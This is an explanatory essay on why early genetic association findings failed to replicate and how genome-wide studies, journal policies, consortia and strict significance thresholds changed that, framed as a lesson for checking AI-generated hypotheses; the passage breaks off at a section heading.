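# Discovery and replication in genome-wide association studies, and their use for checking AI-generated hypotheses

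## Why early genetic associations failed to replicate

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests hundreds of thousands to millions of places in the human genome for association with a disease or another trait. Geneticists adopted the method in the 2000s. Before that, they usually tested one gene or a few at a time, and most of the links they reported between genes and diseases did not reappear when other teams looked for them. Geneticists responded by using stricter statistical thresholds and much larger samples, and by requiring that findings be confirmed in new participants. Their results have replicated far more often since. This history is now relevant outside genetics because AI systems can propose scientific hypotheses in large numbers. An AI-generated hypothesis (a testable claim that an AI system proposes or selects) needs checking as much as any claim about a gene.

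### What an association study measures

A variant is a place in the genome where people differ. The most common kind is a single-nucleotide polymorphism (SNP), a difference in a single chemical letter. The different versions of a variant are called alleles, and a person has two copies of most of the genome, one from each parent.

To link a variant to a disease, researchers usually make a case-control comparison. They recruit people who have the disease (cases) and people who do not (controls), and count how many in each group carry a given allele. Suppose the counts come out like this:

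| | Carry the allele | Do not carry it |
|---|---|---|
| 500 cases | 200 | 300 |
| 500 controls | 150 | 350 |

The odds of carrying the allele are 200 to 300 among cases and 150 to 350 among controls. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.56. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association.

Chance alone will make two groups differ a little, so researchers also compute a P-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the allele had nothing to do with the disease. Here it is about 0.0009, well below the 0.05 threshold that most fields have long used for "significance". If the study had only 100 cases and 100 controls, with the same percentages of 40% and 30%, the odds ratio would still be 1.56, but the P-value would rise to 0.14 and the result would no longer be significant. A study's power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size, if the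 effect is real. For a true difference of 40% against 30%, the larger study has about 91% power at the 0.05 threshold and the smaller one about 32%.

Parents pass on DNA in long stretches, so nearby variants tend to be inherited together. Geneticists call the resulting correlation linkage disequilibrium. It lets a team that reads one variant learn a good deal about nearby variants it hasn't read, but it also means that the variant associated with a disease may not be the one that affects it. The correlation also differs between populations. *Replication in Genome-Wide Association Studies* (Kraft, Zeggini and Ioannidis, 2009) points out that a variant that closely tracks the causal variant in one population may show no detectable association with the disease in another.

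For most of the twentieth century, geneticists looked for disease genes by linkage, tracing which stretches of DNA were inherited along with a disease in families. This works for variants with large effects. According to the 2014 review *Association Claims in the Sequencing Era*, the first widely used alternative for common diseases was the candidate-gene study, in which researchers test one or a few genes chosen in advance for their supposed biological role. A genome-wide study tests variants across the genome without first guessing which genes are involved.

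### The candidate-gene record

*A comprehensive review of genetic association studies* (Hirschhorn, Lohmueller and colleagues, 2002) counted over 600 reported associations between common variants and disease. Researchers had studied 166 of these at least three times, and only 6 of those had replicated consistently.

Well over half of the other 160 associations were found again at least once. A single repeat is weak evidence, because if an association is false and ten more teams test it at the 0.05 threshold, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them gets a significant result. But real effects would also replicate only occasionally if they were too small for most of the studies to detect.

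Pooling the studies of each association (meta-analysis) helps to separate the two explanations. Across 370 studies of 36 associations, the first study's result correlated only modestly with later results, and the first study often suggested a stronger effect than later studies found. First studies could also miss an association. A chart in The Scientist's *Wrong First Impressions* (2004) lists eight topics on which the first study differed from later ones by more than chance would explain, and eight others on which the first study claimed no significant result but the pooled evidence eventually reached significance.

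A second pooled analysis, of 301 studies covering 25 associations, was more encouraging. Far more follow-up studies agreed with the first positive report than false positives alone could explain. The excess was concentrated in 11 of the 25 associations, and for 8 of those the pooled follow-up studies gave a significant replication with a modest effect. The 8 out of 25 isn't directly comparable with the earlier 6 out of 166, because pooled data can confirm an association that most of the individual studies missed.

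PPARG, a gene involved in the body's response to insulin, is the standard example. An initial study reported that a common variant in it tripled the risk of type 2 diabetes, but four of the next five publications failed to confirm the link. Altshuler, Hirschhorn and colleagues (2000), in *The common PPARgamma Pro12Ala polymorphism is associated with decreased risk*, retested 16 published associations with type 2 diabetes and related traits, using families to guard against differences in ancestry and extra samples to raise statistical power. They confirmed only the PPARG association. In over 3,000 people, the more common allele raised risk 1.25-fold, with a P-value of 0.002. All six earlier studies, including the four that had failed to confirm the link, were statistically compatible with an effect of that size. The first study had greatly overestimated a real effect, and most of the later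 ones had too few participants to detect it. Although the effect is small, about 85% of the gene copies in the population are of the riskier type, so Altshuler and colleagues estimated that the variant might influence as much as a quarter of type 2 diabetes.

Genome-wide data later allowed a broader check of earlier candidates. Of 159 genome-wide articles published up to August 2008, 100 addressed genes or regions that earlier work had proposed. Counting one variant per region and trait, these articles contained 291 candidate associations with P below 0.05, and 41 with P below 10<sup>-7</sup>. Among the 41, the 22 that concerned yes-or-no traits, such as having a disease, had large effects, with a median odds ratio of 2.91, compared with 1.30 for the 60 equally well-supported associations that the same genome-wide studies had discovered. Many of the confirmed candidates also had unusually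 strong biological support, such as being in a gene where rare mutations were already known to have a related effect. The link between the gene APOE and Alzheimer's disease, the subject of 797 earlier publications, was confirmed. In coronary artery disease and the cancers, where a huge number of candidate studies had been published, no earlier candidate reached P below 10<sup>-7</sup>.

These counts can't be turned into a failure rate, because 59 of the articles gave no data on old candidates and many of the others reported only the candidates that did well. The check was lenient in that it counted a hit anywhere in the proposed region, even at a different variant from the original one. But it must also have missed some true candidates, because a genome-wide study of 1,000 cases and 1,000 controls has only 12% power to detect an odds ratio of 1.5 at P below 10<sup>-7</sup> when the allele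 has a frequency of 10%.

### The depression genes

Depression provides a much more decisive test. Twin studies attribute roughly 37% of the variation in liability to depression to genetic differences, and in the 1990s the gene SLC6A4 was an obvious place to look. It encodes the serotonin transporter, a protein that carries the chemical messenger serotonin back into nerve cells, and the most widely prescribed antidepressants work by blocking this protein. A variant called 5-HTTLPR lies near the start of the gene. It is a stretch of repeated DNA with a short and a long allele, and the short allele makes the gene less active. The variant was also common and large, which made it easy to measure with the techniques of the day.

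*Variability in the Effect of 5-HTTLPR on Depression* recounts how researchers quickly linked the short allele to anxious personality traits, to stronger reactions in the amygdala (a brain region involved in fear) and, weakly, to depression itself. Other teams that tried to replicate the link with depression got inconsistent results.

Caspi and colleagues (2003), in *Influence of life stress on depression*, proposed an explanation for the inconsistency, which was that the short allele does harm only in people who undergo stress. They analyzed 847 members of a New Zealand birth cohort, recorded 14 kinds of stressful event between the ages of 21 and 26, and assessed depression at 26. Stressful events predicted depression more strongly among carriers of the short allele. Among people with four or more events, 33% of short-allele carriers had become depressed, against 17% of people with two long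 alleles, but the latter group contained only 29 people, five of whom had become depressed. The tests for an interaction between gene and stress used the whole sample, but their results were still not overwhelming, with P-values of 0.02 for symptoms and 0.056 for a diagnosis of major depression.

The study was fairly careful. The team considered whether a tendency to get into stressful situations might itself be inherited. If it were, events after age 21 might have "predicted" depression at 18 or 21, but they did not. The team also wrote that speculation about clinical uses was premature until others had replicated the result. Others were less cautious. Scientific American reported that one gene could more than double the risk that stressful events would leave a person depressed. Some researchers proposed selling a gene test to the public, according to a 2009 press release from the US National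 Institute of Mental Health, *Much Touted “Depression Risk Gene” May Not Add to Risk After All*. By July 2018 the paper had over 8,000 citations.

Meta-analyses disagreed for a decade. The 2009 press release announced one that covered 14 studies and 14,250 participants and found no effect of the gene, alone or combined with stress. *Individual biological sensitivity to environmental influences* lists two later ones that did find an effect, one of 81 studies with a P-value below one in a million, the other of 51,449 participants with a small odds ratio of 1.18. Pooling published results cannot correct for unpublished studies, or for analyses that each team shaped to its own data. For *Collaborative meta-analysis finds no evidence of a strong interaction* (2018), Culverhouse, Saccone and colleagues therefore published their protocol first, invited groups with unpublished data to join, and had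 every group run the same analysis script. With 31 data sets and 38,802 people, they found no significant interaction in any subgroup or under any definition. They did not rule out a modest effect that appears only in limited situations.

Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, extended the test from one gene to 18. They chose these by searching the literature for every gene that at least ten papers had studied in connection with depression, and identified the most studied variant in 16 of them. They preregistered their main analyses, filing the plan publicly before running them. The data came from the UK Biobank, a large collection of genetic and health data on British volunteers, and an international psychiatric genetics consortium. Together these covered 621,214 people, with between 62,138 and 443,264 in any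 one analysis.

Defenders of the candidate genes attributed earlier failures in large samples to crude measures of depression, neglect of the environment, the omission of repeat variants such as 5-HTTLPR, and the strict significance thresholds of genome-wide studies. The study by Border and colleagues addressed all four objections. It used eight measures of depression, from a lifetime diagnosis to the number of episodes, and five measures of adversity, including childhood abuse and poverty. The biobank had not measured the repeat variants, so the researchers inferred them from neighboring SNPs using linkage disequilibrium, with an estimated accuracy of about 92% or better. They also set a lenient significance threshold of about 0.003 (0.05 divided by the 16 variants).

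Only one result passed the significance threshold. Each copy of a variant in the gene COMT changed current symptom scores by a factor of 0.983 (P = 0.002), an effect so small that a study would need more than 100,000 people to detect it reliably. No interaction with adversity passed the threshold. Border and colleagues ran about 40 tests on each variant, or about 640 in all, so about two results should have passed by chance. For 5-HTTLPR, the lowest P-value for a direct effect was 0.138. As a set, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes. One of them, DRD2, was strongly associated with depression in the consortium data when Border and colleagues combined all its variants, but not in the UK Biobank, and the reason is unclear.

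Bad measurement probably did not hide the effects. Childhood trauma, measured in the same questionnaires, raised the odds of a lifetime diagnosis by a factor of 1.655, with a P-value of about 10<sup>-225</sup>. The corresponding estimate for the interaction between trauma and 5-HTTLPR was 0.988, very close to the value of 1 that means no interaction. In simulations that replaced half of all diagnoses and half of all trauma reports with coin tosses, a sample of this size still had nearly 100% power to find effects that a typical small study could have detected.

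The study cannot rule out very small effects for some of the old candidates. When the team looked in the UK Biobank for the 16 strongest associations from the consortium's genome-wide study, only three passed the same lenient threshold, about as many as they expected given a median power of 14%. The study does rule out effects as large as those reported in the candidate-gene literature, which were the only ones anyone had offered evidence for.

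### What went wrong

Border and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of genes was defensible given what psychiatrists knew in the 1990s. The problems were how little each study could add to the initial guess and how the field then used the results.

Researchers' hypotheses were much less likely to be right than they seemed. Kraft and colleagues give the example of a trait for which roughly 100 of 10 million variants matter. For a variant picked at random, the prior odds are then about 1 to 99,999, meaning the odds that the hypothesis is true before anyone sees the study's data. Biological reasoning was supposed to improve on random picking, but for depression it apparently did not. A 0.05 threshold lets through one in twenty of the false hypotheses that researchers test. That is tolerable when a fair share of the hypotheses are true, but when hardly any are, most positive findings will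 be false (the exact proportion also depends on power). Sholom Wacholder, a biostatistician at the US National Institutes of Health, told The Scientist that when testing a hypothesis was a big investment, "only the best candidates had a shot". Faster, cheaper methods made the problem worse because researchers began testing hypotheses that had never looked likely.

Samples were also far too small for the effects in question. A review of 103 candidate studies of gene–environment interaction from 2000 to 2009 found a median sample of 345 people. The strongest single association in the large genome-wide study of depression that Border and colleagues drew on has an odds ratio of 1.044, and detecting it with 80% power takes about 34,100 people, even at the 0.05 threshold. Low power hides many true effects and, on average, exaggerates those that are detected, because an estimate from a small study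 has to be large to reach significance. This overestimation is called the winner's curse, and the threefold risk first reported for PPARG is an example. A team that plans its next study around an inflated estimate recruits too few people and can then fail to confirm a true finding.

The 0.05 threshold assumes one test, but candidate-gene researchers could choose from many. A study with four kinds of stress, three measures of depression and two ways of grouping the genotypes allows 24 tests. If the tests were independent and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one P-value below 0.05 would be 71%. Real tests overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still far above 5%. Testing subgroups adds more chances of a false positive. Patsopoulos, Tatsioni and Ioannidis (2007) examined prominent claims that a gene affects men and women differently. Of the 188 claims for which they had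 the data to redo the comparison, only 83 reached P below 0.05. Of the 60 claims that seemed best supported internally, one had replicated consistently in at least two other studies. A possible example from the depression literature is a 2016 study whose title reports an interaction with 5-HTTLPR for *Financial difficulties but not other types of recent negative life events*. The difference between kinds of stress may be real, or it may come from selecting the best of several tests. Only a new sample analyzed for financial difficulties alone could distinguish the two explanations.

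Researchers also had leeway in what they counted as a replication. One team would report an association with a SNP, and the next would test a different SNP in the same gene, get a P-value below 0.05 and claim to have confirmed the finding. Kraft and colleagues call this "moving the goalposts". The more SNPs a team tests in a gene, the more likely it is that at least one will meet that threshold by chance. Some teams claimed confirmation even when the opposite allele was associated with higher risk. Both kinds of claim were hard to dismiss outright because of linkage disequilibrium. Two SNPs can be proxies for the same causal variant, and their correlation with it can differ between populations. But Kraft and colleagues argue that a reversed association is unlikely when the populations have similar ancestry, and that anyone who invokes this explanation bears the burden of proof.

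Journals and authors then published positive results selectively. In the same review of gene–environment studies, 96% of novel findings were significant, compared with 27% of replication attempts. The replication attempts that found nothing had larger samples than those that reported success, the reverse of what one would expect if the effects were real. Counting the positive papers, or pooling them in a meta-analysis, would therefore have been badly misleading. Researchers who spoke to The Scientist in 2004 wanted more negative findings published, but they disagreed about whether replication could be predicted. Kirk Lohmueller, a co-author of the 2002 review, said that larger studies and studies with family-based controls were more likely to replicate, while Trikalinos, another researcher on the problem, doubted that there was any clear way to predict it.

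Differences in ancestry between cases and controls, which geneticists call population stratification, can produce an association even without chance or selective reporting. For example, 50% of people in one population and 20% in another might carry an allele that has no effect on disease in either. If a team recruits 300 cases and 200 controls from the first population, and 200 cases and 300 controls from the second, it will find the allele in about 190 cases and 160 controls, which gives an odds ratio of 1.30 and a P-value of 0.047. A larger sample only makes the spurious difference more significant, and a second team that recruits with the same imbalance will find the same association. The bias is hard to distinguish from a real effect because the true effects of common variants are usually no bigger. Kraft and colleagues put the expected odds ratios below 1.5. Comparing relatives, as Altshuler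 and colleagues did, largely removes the problem, but relatives are much harder to recruit. It is unclear how many of the failed candidate findings were due to stratification rather than to chance and selection, though several critics have argued that most candidate-gene studies did too little to control for it.

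## Who required replication and how the rule was enforced

Journal editors began asking for replication while the candidate-gene literature was still growing. In 1999 *Nature Genetics* published an editorial, "Freely associating", that included replication among the features its editors hoped to see in papers linking a gene to a disease. "Ideally", such papers would have large samples and small P-values, and would "contain an initial study as well as an independent replication" (quoted in Buxbaum, Baron-Cohen and Devlin, 2010, *Genetics in psychiatry*). The editors also hoped for a high odds ratio, which few common variants turned out to have. According to *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2007), they would accept evidence that the variant has a physiological effect in place of a second sample.

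In 2005, *Thorax*, a journal of respiratory medicine, was receiving about eight genetic association papers a month. That year, *A guide to assessing the validity of genetic association studies* warned authors that the journal was unlikely to send out for review any paper that ignored the guidance, which generally required either a large sample or replication in two independent populations. Hegab, Sakamoto and colleagues, in *Assessing the validity of genetic association studies*, objected that some of the eight association studies *Thorax* had published since 2004 did not meet these standards. One of them, on cystic fibrosis, had too few patients and did not correct for multiple testing. Hall and Blakey, who wrote the guidance, replied that standards rise over time and that they had not meant the guidance as "strict dogma".

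Asking for replication achieves little if journals reject failed replications. In 2003 *PLoS Biology* published suggestive evidence that the gene GAD2 affects the risk of obesity. Two years later a separate team with much larger samples could not reproduce the finding, and the journal published that result too. In *Replication Publication*, Patterson and Cardon (2005) promised that the journal would judge replication studies on their merits, whether positive or negative. They added that *PLoS Biology* and its sister journal *PLoS Genetics* were too selective to solve publication bias by themselves.

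### The 2007 working group

By 2006 researchers could test hundreds of thousands of SNPs at once, which threatened to produce many more false positives than before. The National Cancer Institute and the National Human Genome Research Institute, both part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), convened a working group to propose standards. Manolio (2008), in *Why Can’t Anyone Reproduce the Findings of My “Discovery” Study?*, lists 33 members and dates the group to November 10, 2006. The members included Altshuler, Hirschhorn and Wacholder, who had all worked on the failures of candidate-gene research, as well as journal editors and staff of the two institutes. The group published its conclusions in *Nature* in June 2007 as *Replicating genotype–phenotype associations*, which addressed what constitutes replication of such an association and how researchers can best achieve it.

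The group called replication "essential for establishing the credibility" of an association, but also wrote that "requiring replication with every initial study may not be necessary", as long as the authors stress that an unreplicated result is preliminary. These statements are compatible because a team could publish an unreplicated association, but researchers should not go far with the expensive work of finding the causal variant and developing treatments until someone had conclusively replicated it. The group saw value in publishing unreplicated associations if the team released its full results for others to use. It was willing to relax the expectation of replication where attempting it would be unethical or where a finding was urgent for public health. For rare diseases with no further patients to study, it wanted the criteria to stay as close to the usual rigor as possible, with laboratory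 and other biological evidence helping to show whether an association was plausible.

The group offered its checklist only as a guide for authors, editors and referees, and could not stop a journal from publishing a study. It encouraged journals that published an initial genome-wide study to publish good follow-up studies too, perhaps within three to nine months.

### What journals demanded

Other guidance remained divided. Little, Higgins and colleagues (2009), in *STrengthening the REporting of Genetic Association Studies (STREGA)*, cited seven publications favoring replication as part of the paper and two arguing that this was unnecessary or even unreasonable. Their checklist asks authors only to state whether a study is a first report, a replication or both, and they told editors not to use it to screen submissions. Buxbaum and Baron-Cohen, who edited *Molecular Autism*, were much stricter.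 With Devlin, they called replication in the same report "the sine qua non for a meaningful conclusion".

The best-known rule came from the journal *Behavior Genetics*. Hewitt (2011), in *Editorial Policy on Candidate Gene Association and Candidate Gene-by-Environment Interaction Studies*, wrote that "direct replication should be a minimum requirement" for candidate-gene studies of complex traits. By direct replication he meant testing the same predictor, outcome and statistical model in an independent sample. Yet the operative sentence was softer: a paper "should usually have one or more" of four characteristics. It could be

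- a well-powered replication of an earlier finding, whatever the result;
- a new finding with a well-powered replication in the same paper;
- a new finding from a well-powered study that reached genome-wide significance (conventionally P below 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup>) after allowing for every trait, environment and subgroup tested;
- a meta-analysis.

Under the third option, the journal would consider a new association without a second sample. The *Journal of Abnormal Child Psychology* based its policy on Hewitt's and kept a similar exception. *Editorial Policy for Candidate Gene Studies* (Johnston, Lahey and Matthys, 2013) called it "necessary" to replicate a new association in the same manuscript, but said an editor might waive this for an otherwise strong study with a P-value below about 10<sup>-8</sup>. It also accepted a random split of one large sample as a strong form of replication. Buxbaum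 and colleagues had warned against relying on such splits, because both halves may contain the same errors in diagnosis or genotyping.

Barsh, Copenhaver and colleagues (2012) wrote in *Guidelines for Genome-Wide Association Studies* that *PLoS Genetics* would in most cases require genome-wide significance, "ideally accompanied by independent replication". They described their policy as "guidelines rather than dogmatic requirements".

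The genetics journals with the strictest policies required either a replication or very strong statistical evidence for a new association, and editors could make exceptions. It is therefore an exaggeration to say that genetics journals "mandated" replication.

Editors and reviewers often applied such standards before anyone wrote them down. Hewitt reported that his editorial board had already become more cautious about candidate-gene papers, and Johnston and colleagues said that their list reflected recent editorial decisions. In *Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?*, Liu, Papasian and colleagues (2008) wrote that replication was commonly used to validate genome-wide findings, but objected that true associations can fail the test. In a blog post, *About replication validity of genetic association studies and illogical journal policies*, a researcher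 complains that editorial boards resist a strong association found in just one study, though geneticists accept a causal mutation found in a single family.

But no single editor could keep a weak finding out of the literature, because authors could submit a rejected paper to many other journals. Little and colleagues counted about 1,500 journals that had published articles on genetic associations.

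### Consortia and shared data

A research group with one set of patients usually needed people from other groups' studies to replicate its findings. It also had little chance of finding much on its own. Suppose an allele makes up 30% of the gene copies in a population and each copy raises the odds of a disease by a factor of 1.2. A group with 1,000 cases and 1,000 controls has about a 0.3% chance of detecting this association at genome-wide significance. If ten such groups pool their data, the chance is about 99.9%.

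Manolio describes a prostate cancer study from the Cancer Genetic Markers of Susceptibility project in which the strongest association did not stand out in the first sample. The researchers first tested 527,869 SNPs in 1,172 cases and 1,157 controls, then tested about 27,000 of the more promising SNPs in a further 3,941 cases and 3,964 controls. The SNP with the strongest combined evidence, a P-value of 7 × 10<sup>-13</sup>, had ranked 24,223rd in the first sample, where its P-value was 0.042.

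Groups that joined a consortium had to share data and credit. One genome-wide study of autism from 2009, which Buxbaum and colleagues cite, has 56 authors. But a group that stayed out risked having an underpowered study and no replication to show an editor. The working group also favored consortia because several independent studies usually cover more varied populations and environments than one large study, which gives a better idea of how widely a finding applies.

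Consortia could keep the cost of replication down by testing fewer variants as they added people. Manolio gives these figures for a breast cancer study that Easton and colleagues published in 2007:

| Stage | SNPs tested | Cases | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 266,722 | 408 | 400 |
| Second | 13,023 | 3,990 | 3,916 |
| Third | 31 | 23,734 | 23,639 |

The third stage drew on more than 20 separate studies and had almost 60 times as many participants as the first, but it accounted for less than 1% of the study's genotype measurements because only 31 SNPs were left to test. Six SNPs remained at the end.

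Shared genotyping technology made the results of different groups comparable. In the candidate-gene era, several European teams appeared to confirm a link between the gene DTNBP1 and schizophrenia, but they had measured different sets of variants. When other researchers placed six of these studies on a common map, the combination of alleles associated with the disease was different in each study. A commercial genotyping chip measures the same SNPs in every cohort. When two groups had used different chips, researchers could infer many of the missing SNPs from reference data.

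NIH also set up a public archive, the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), for the studies it supported and others. Under the plan the working group described in 2007, anyone could see study documents and summary data, and researchers could apply for individual records with the names removed. Such an archive lets skeptics reanalyze a result and can supply a replication sample to a team that has none. By 2010 Buxbaum and colleagues found it hard to imagine a study of a common condition that could not obtain a replication sample, given the DNA collections then available. *PLoS Genetics* went further in its 2012 guidelines and expected authors to release complete genetic and trait data unless they had a compelling reason not to, usually an ethical one.

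### Whether the rule changed behavior

Editorials alone did not fix candidate-gene research. Twelve years after "Freely associating", Hewitt wrote that many of the previous decade's published findings in psychiatric and behavior genetics were probably wrong or misleading. Buxbaum and colleagues counted more than 100 published association studies of autism and related conditions, of which fewer than 10 had replicated consistently. In *Candidate and non-candidate genes in behavior genetics* (2013), Flint and Munafò found that candidate genes such as the serotonin transporter still dominated genetic studies of brain imaging and the search for gene–environment interactions.

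Cheaper genotyping was not enough to make results reliable either. It let more laboratories run small studies, and the number of articles on gene–disease associations published each year more than doubled between 2001 and 2008. Genome-wide studies could also be unreliable. The *American Journal of Human Genetics* published one on Parkinson's disease in 2005 and a set of reports that failed to replicate it the next year.

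The combination of genome-wide testing and large samples around 2007 probably did more than any policy to make replication normal. A test of 500,000 SNPs yields about 25,000 P-values below 0.05 by chance. Researchers therefore needed a stricter threshold, a second sample or both to interpret their data, whatever editors asked for. The timing also suggests that researchers were replicating findings before the rules were written. The breast cancer study by Easton and colleagues appeared online 11 days before the working group's paper, and its researchers must have begun collecting data long before the group was formed. In a note added in proof, the working group cited recent papers that had replicated findings in breast cancer, type 2 diabetes and coronary disease. One of its members, David Hunter, was the first author of another of the breast cancer studies.

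*Advancing digital sensing in mental health research* (2024) gives the working group more credit, attributing the rapid adoption of rigorous criteria to "these and other efforts". But it cites genetics as a precedent for setting standards in another field, and the sequence of events is equally consistent with the group having written down what the best-funded teams were already doing.

Editors probably had more influence over when replication took place. Candidate-gene researchers had usually published first and left others to check the result. A team that expected reviewers to ask for a second sample had a reason to find one before submitting, and cheap genotyping and consortia made this feasible. It is impossible to say how much of the change was due to editors, because journals tightened their policies in the same years that samples grew, and there was no comparison group. For a long time,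 no one checked whether the practice worked. *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability* (2017) grew out of a discussion of how well replication within the same paper performed, during which its researchers discovered that no data existed to settle the question.

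## Setting the significance threshold

The conventional threshold for genome-wide significance is P below 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup>, which is 0.05 divided by one million. Geneticists have justified it in two ways, one based on the number of tests in a genome-wide study and the other on the odds that any particular variant affects the disease. Both arguments lead to similar thresholds, but the second explains much better why candidate-gene studies went wrong.

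### Counting the tests

At a threshold of 0.05, a million tests of variants that have no effect would produce about 50,000 false positives. The usual remedy, a Bonferroni correction, is to divide 0.05 by the number of tests. For a million independent tests, this gives a threshold of 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup>, which leaves about a 5% chance of even one false positive.

Many studies now test several million variants, but linkage disequilibrium makes these tests partly redundant. At the extreme, two SNPs whose alleles always occur together give the same P-value, so testing the second does not add to the risk of a false positive. The threshold should therefore reflect the effective number of independent tests, which is the number of unrelated tests that would carry the same risk of a false positive.

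Risch and Merikangas proposed the threshold of 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup> in 1996, in *The Future of Genetic Studies of Complex Human Diseases*, before anyone could run a genome-wide association study. They assumed that researchers had found all human genes, perhaps 100,000, and knew five variants in each. With two alleles per variant, that makes a million tests. Humans turned out to have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and Risch and Merikangas expected linkage disequilibrium to reduce the number of tests. But they wanted to show that association studies would be practical even at a very strict threshold, which didn't require a precise count. For an allele with a frequency of 50% that raises risk 1.5-fold, they calculated that linkage analysis would need 17,997 families to reach 80% power, while an association test at 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup> would need 949.

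Later estimates used real genetic data. The International HapMap Consortium, which cataloged common variants in several populations, estimated in 2005 that testing every common variant in a stretch of 500,000 DNA letters was equivalent to 150 independent tests in people of European descent. The genome has about 6,000 such stretches, so *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* (2007) put the total at 900,000 to 1,000,000 tests. Pe'er and colleagues also used HapMap data in *Estimation of the multiple testing burden for genomewide association studies* (2008) and estimated a million tests for Europeans and two million for Africans.

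Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, estimated the threshold differently. They had genetic data on 2,989 British people who had served as controls in a large study. They labeled a random half of them "cases", tested about 359,000 SNPs for association with this label, and recorded the smallest P-value. They repeated the procedure 10,000 times. Because the labels were random, every association was false, and in 5% of the repetitions the smallest P-value was below about 2.2 × 10<sup>-7</sup>. Using that value as the threshold for those SNPs would therefore keep the chance of any false positive at 5%. It corresponds to about 228,000 independent tests.

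The SNPs on a genotyping chip are only a sample of the common variants in the genome, so Dudbridge and Gusnanto also had to estimate what would happen if they could test them all. They repeated the calculation with random subsets of their SNPs and saw that the effective number of tests rose almost in proportion at first, then more slowly as additional SNPs increasingly duplicated the others. They described this with the curve

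effective tests = μx / (k + x)

where x is the number of SNPs relative to the full set, μ is the ceiling that the count approaches as SNPs become infinitely dense, and k is the value of x at which the count is half the ceiling. The ceiling came out at 693,138 tests for the whole genome, which gives a threshold of 7.2 × 10<sup>-8</sup>, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.3 to 8.9 × 10<sup>-8</sup>.

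That interval is probably too narrow, because it reflects random variation in the shuffling and subsampling but not the choice of curve. That choice matters because, with k at 1.88, the data reached only about a third of the way to the ceiling. Dudbridge and Gusnanto advised treating such thresholds as informal guidelines. Still, their estimate is close to HapMap's, which is reassuring because HapMap extrapolated from a few densely measured regions to the whole genome, while they extrapolated from sparse data on the whole genome to complete density.

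Some researchers correct only for the variants they tested. *Genetic Determinants of Telomere Length in African American Youth* (2018) reduced 7.5 million variants to 431,896 independent tests and so adopted a looser threshold of 1.2 × 10<sup>-7</sup>. This is surprisingly few tests for a population of largely African ancestry, given that Pe'er and colleagues estimated two million for Africans. The low count may be due to the method, a quick calculation from the correlations between variants instead of shuffling labels. When Dudbridge and Gusnanto tried a different shortcut on their own data, it gave 33,279 tests, while shuffling gave 227,838.

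Dudbridge and Gusnanto also objected to the principle of correcting only for the number of tests performed. If someone tests a single SNP picked at random and gets a P-value of 0.05, a Bonferroni correction changes nothing, because there was only one test. Yet it would be absurd to announce a discovery, because there was almost no reason to expect an association at that SNP. They concluded that the threshold should reflect the whole genome, however few variants a team tests.

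### Starting from the prior odds

The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, a collaboration of over 50 British research groups, used this reasoning to set its threshold. In 2007 it published a study of seven common diseases, with about 2,000 cases of each and 3,000 shared controls. Its researchers considered how likely a true association was at any given place in the genome, and did not accept that they should correct for the number of tests.

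They supposed that the genome contains a million independent regions, and that ten of these contain a gene for the disease that a study could detect. The prior odds for any one region are then about 1 to 100,000. With power of 0.5, the study will find five of the ten. With a threshold of 5 × 10<sup>-7</sup>, it will also pick up half a false region on average, because a million times 5 × 10<sup>-7</sup> is 0.5. True findings will therefore outnumber false ones by 10 to 1. In general,

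posterior odds = prior odds × power / threshold

where the posterior odds are the odds that an association is real once it has passed the threshold. Power is the chance that a real association passes, and the threshold is the chance that a false one does, so dividing the first by the second gives the number of times by which a positive result multiplies the odds.

The consortium reported 21 associations between single SNPs and diseases at this threshold. Dudbridge and Gusnanto noted that ten of the first eleven attempts at replication had succeeded, which matches odds of 10 to 1, though eleven attempts are too few to confirm the calculation. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* (2016) reports that virtually all 21 have replicated. Only three of the 21 had P-values above 8 × 10<sup>-8</sup>, so these replications don't show that 5 × 10<sup>-7</sup> was strict enough. Geneticists later settled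 on 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup>, which raises the odds to 100 to 1 on the consortium's assumptions.

Low power makes a positive result less trustworthy as well as less likely. If power is 0.05 instead of 0.5, the posterior odds of a true association are ten times lower at the same threshold. Small studies therefore need stricter thresholds than large ones, but the consortium observed that they often used looser ones.

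Two cases with illustrative numbers show how much the threshold matters. The first resembles a typical candidate-gene study and the second a genome-wide study. The candidate gene has higher prior odds because researchers chose it for a biological reason.

| | Candidate-gene study | Genome-wide study |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 10,000 |
| Power | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Threshold | 0.05 | 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup> |
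| A positive result multiplies the odds by | 4 | 10,000,000 |
| Odds after one positive study | 1 to 250 | 1,000 to 1 |

A second positive candidate-gene study of the same kind multiplies the odds by four again, to about 1 to 62, so the association is still almost certainly false even though it has "replicated". The odds would become roughly even only after five positive studies in a row, and five studies of a real effect would all be positive only about once in 3,000 tries.

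Larger samples would increase power, but even a study with perfect power multiplies the odds that an association is real by at most 20 if its threshold is 0.05. It would take six consecutive positive results to match one from the genome-wide study. This also assumes that every attempt is published, which was far from true of candidate-gene studies.

Dudbridge and Gusnanto consider a threshold of 0.05 suitable when the prior odds of a true association are between even and 10 to 1 against. With 80% power and prior odds of 2 to 1 against, a positive result at this threshold gives odds of 8 to 1 in favor. An association that has passed a strict threshold at discovery usually has odds of 2 to 1 against or better before it is retested, so a second test at a looser threshold can be informative.

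The obvious weakness of this approach is that nobody knows the prior odds. The consortium thought its estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or so in either direction. *The genetic aspects of multiple sclerosis* (2009) reaches the same figure of 1 to 100,000 for that disease by counting variants instead of regions. But even if the true prior odds were 1 to 1,000,000, a result that met the 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup> threshold in a study with power of 0.5 would have odds of 10 to 1 in favor of a real association. At a threshold of 0.001, the odds would be only 1 to 100, even with perfect power and prior odds of 1 to 100,000. The calculation also covers only false positives due to chance, not those due to population stratification.

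### When the threshold has to change

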